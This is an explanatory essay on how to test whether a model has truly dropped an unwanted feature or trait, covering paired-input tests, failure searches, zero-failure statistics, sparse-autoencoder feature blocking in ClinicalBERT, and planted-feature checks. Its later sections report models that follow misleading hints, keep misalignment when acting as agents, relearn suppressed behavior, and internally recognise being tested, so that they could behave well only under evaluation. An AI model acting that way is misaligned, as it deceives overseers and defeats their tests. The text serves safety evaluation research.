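
### What each test leaves open

The driving program with the brake light shows how the main kinds of test differ:

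| Test | Applied to the driving program | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | Predict the driver's actions in new recordings | Whether the program uses the light or the pedestrian |
| Paired inputs | Show the same scene with the light on and off | Other scenes, and other inputs that carry the same information |
| Breaking the correlation in use | Disconnect the light and let the program drive | Other correlations that still hold on the test route |
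| Searching for failures | Look for a scene in which the light changes the braking | Every scene the search missed |
| Reading or blocking internal features | Find and block the network's response to the light | Whether the network also represents the light elsewhere |

Held-out error is the weakest test of whether an incidental feature has been dropped, because it was lower for the worse Pong policy. It is still useful for checking that removing a feature has not made the system worse at its ordinary task.

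Paired inputs give a direct measure of a feature's effect. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, used them to measure how often models follow a misleading hint. They asked 200 multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. Their measure is

exploit rate = right answers that switch to the hinted option / all right answers without the hint.

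OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered 115 questions correctly without the hint. With the hint, it switched to the wrong option on 30 of them, or 26.1%. This rate excludes questions the model already got wrong without the hint, which keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as effects of the hint.

A pair shows the feature's effect only in combination with the rest of the input. In the Hitler experiment, adding the "unexpected character" prompt had no unusual effect unless the question also asked for the start and end markers. A tester who left out the markers could have compared thousands of pairs without finding the effect.

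Running the whole system can reveal failures that build up through its own actions, which tests on fixed pairs can't show. But the tester has to break the right correlation. π0.5, for example, performed well with unfamiliar camera angles but not with swapped ones. Results can also depend on how the model is used. After safety training on chats, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model showed no misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when it acted as an agent.

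If a search for failures finds one prompt that reliably revives a trait, that proves the model can still show it, but an unsuccessful search proves little. Dubiński and colleagues think that a developer who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the right cues.

A search for the trait should also go beyond the prompts the developer used to suppress it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested kinds of prompt that were absent from training, and their method reduced the unwanted trait under all of them. O'Brien and colleagues found that prompts similar in meaning to their training prompts increased harmful answers even without the special "quarantine" token. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies a possible repair, which trains an inoculated model to keep giving its normal answers when the inoculation prompt returns. Its tests also include paraphrases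 and prompts that invoke a persona, since a model could learn to resist only one exact sentence.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose that a system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. For n trials without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

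The limit applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. After 1,000 harmless answers to a question asked without a system prompt, a developer can put the failure rate for that input below about 0.3%. Those answers are not evidence about the same question asked with the inoculation prompt, where the failure rate may be 90%.

Sampling inputs from real use helps, but it can miss a rare cue. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains wording that revives the trait 90% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.09%, and a test with 300 random conversations has a 76% chance of finding no failures. The developer would need about 3,330 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

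Repeated answers to the same question show little about how a model will answer other questions. The usual test for emergent misalignment produces 800 answers to only eight questions. If all the answers were clean, that would limit the failure rate on those questions to about 0.4%. But up to 31% of the questions users ask could still bring out the trait, even if the eight were a random sample of them. Results also vary between training runs. Inoculation with "unexpected character" failed in one run out of ten, so a developer who tested a single model would probably have missed the failure.

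### Blocking features in a clinical model

Behavioral tests do not show how a model reaches its answers. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, examined the internal workings of ClinicalBERT, a small language model for medical text. They trained it to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 days. Such a model may learn from the note's layout or the hospital's standard phrases instead of the patient's condition.

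Their method has four steps:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe ClinicalBERT's internal states using 8,192 features, with only 64 active for each token.
2. A language model examines the ten passages that activate each feature most and describes what the feature responds to. It does this three times.
3. The program marks a feature as an artifact only if all three descriptions attribute it to formatting or to the removal of patients' names, and none links it to mortality.
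4. The program subtracts the artifact features from the internal state while the later layers of ClinicalBERT learn the task.

To check that the choice of features mattered, Mu and Chen also blocked an equal number of features related to mortality. This made the predictions worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking artifacts made them better. So the improvement depended on which features they blocked.

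With the full set of artifacts blocked, the F1 score rose from 0.260 to 0.296. This score is high only if the model identifies most of the patients who die and raises few false alarms. On older notes from the same hospital, the same version scored 0.293, slightly below the 0.297 for ordinary fine-tuning, but another version reached 0.313. The advantage therefore depends on the notes and on details of the method.

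The comparison has other limits. The same number of features may not carry the same amount of information. Each result comes from one training run, and no clinicians checked the labels. A formatting feature may also carry useful information, for example if doctors write longer notes about sicker patients. Because the blocking took place during training, the experiment compares models that learned with different information and doesn't measure how much the ordinary model relied on the artifacts.

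For the finished model, Mu and Chen estimate how much the prediction would change without each feature. In 30 notes, these estimates ranked the features almost exactly as removing them did (a correlation of 0.976). But the sparse autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the internal state, and the rest passes through unchanged, so it could still carry information about the layout to the prediction.

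### Unused on tested inputs, unused on any input, or absent

A developer who reports that a model has "dropped" a feature could mean that the model:

- doesn't use the feature on the tested inputs,
- doesn't use it on any input, or
- no longer contains it.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. For an unwanted trait, "using" the feature means showing the trait. The behavior of the inoculated GPT-4.1 models supports the first claim for questions without a system prompt, but their behavior under the inoculation prompt disproves the other two.

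Testing can establish the second claim only if someone can try every input. For the panel with five lamps, proving that lamp 1 never matters takes 16 pairs, one for each combination of the other four. With 30 lamps, it takes over 536 million pairs. An engineer can instead build the system so that the feature can't reach the policy, as with the covered dashboard. The policy can still use a substitute for the feature, such as the measured velocity that Lee's drone used in place of its last command.

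A model can contain a feature without using it, as π0 did after task scrubbing. The feature often doesn't need to be absent. For example, GPT-4.1 should still be able to answer questions about Hitler, and it is fine for a driver to know that the brake light is on.

Absence matters more when other people can train the model further. He and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 examples, most of which followed a misleading hint, and this raised its exploit rate to 70.3%. Then they suppressed the behavior in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The other, PEARL, uses an idea from DAgger. The model has to continue answers that have already begun to follow the hint, and it earns a reward for reaching the right answer anyway. They measured how much of the behavior returned after further training:

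| Exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B | Ordinary fine-tuning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 examples of following the hint | 35.5% | 21.8% |

The unrelated examples are better evidence that the behavior was still there, because they did not teach it. A model can learn to follow hints from examples of hint-following even if none of the old behavior remains. Relearning from such examples would show that something remained only if the suppressed model relearned the behavior faster than an untrained model learns it. These figures don't show that, since 2,000 examples had originally raised the rate to 70.3%.

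Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken a trait under the inoculation prompt by replacing some of the unwanted answers paired with that prompt with clean ones. The trait declined roughly in proportion to the share of answers replaced. With half of them replaced, the prompt could still bring out a substantial amount of the trait.

### Planting a feature to check the test

When a test finds nothing, the feature may be gone or the test may be unable to detect it. Researchers can tell these apart by planting a feature on purpose, as de Haan and colleagues did when they drew the previous action on the Pong screen. A full check has three steps:

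1. Train several models with the planted feature and several matched models without it.
2. Have testers examine all the models without knowing which is which.
3. Count how many planted features they miss and how often they report one that isn't there.

The matched models are essential because they provide a baseline. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before He and colleagues trained it to follow hints. Without that figure, a tester might take a rate of 20% as a sign of the planted behavior. The number of models also matters, because a test that detects the feature in all 20 models that have it could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

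Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a planted fault to test a tool that describes a language model's internal states in words. One copy of the model turns a state into a short text, a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it. Some succeeded without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment.

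Anthropic also used the tool in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal states indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this. A model that distinguishes tests from real use could behave well only in tests, and no number of harmless test answers would rule this out. The researchers used other methods to support these findings, because the tool is trained to reconstruct states, which doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions.

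A test that finds planted features may still miss natural ones. Researchers usually plant a single strong feature and know what it looks like. A natural feature that a model learned from thousands of varied examples may be weaker and harder to describe.

### How far to trust internal tools

Tools that read a model's internal states are useful but not yet reliable enough to settle whether a feature is gone. Anthropic already uses monitors based on descriptions of internal states, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, does not consider them dependable enough to be the main defense. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar shift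 at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand how well they work. Tests of behavior are becoming weaker too, because Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Lindsey's update, can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves testers less text to examine. For now, a suspicious internal feature is best treated as a lead, which a tester can check by changing the corresponding part of the input and seeing whether the behavior changes too.
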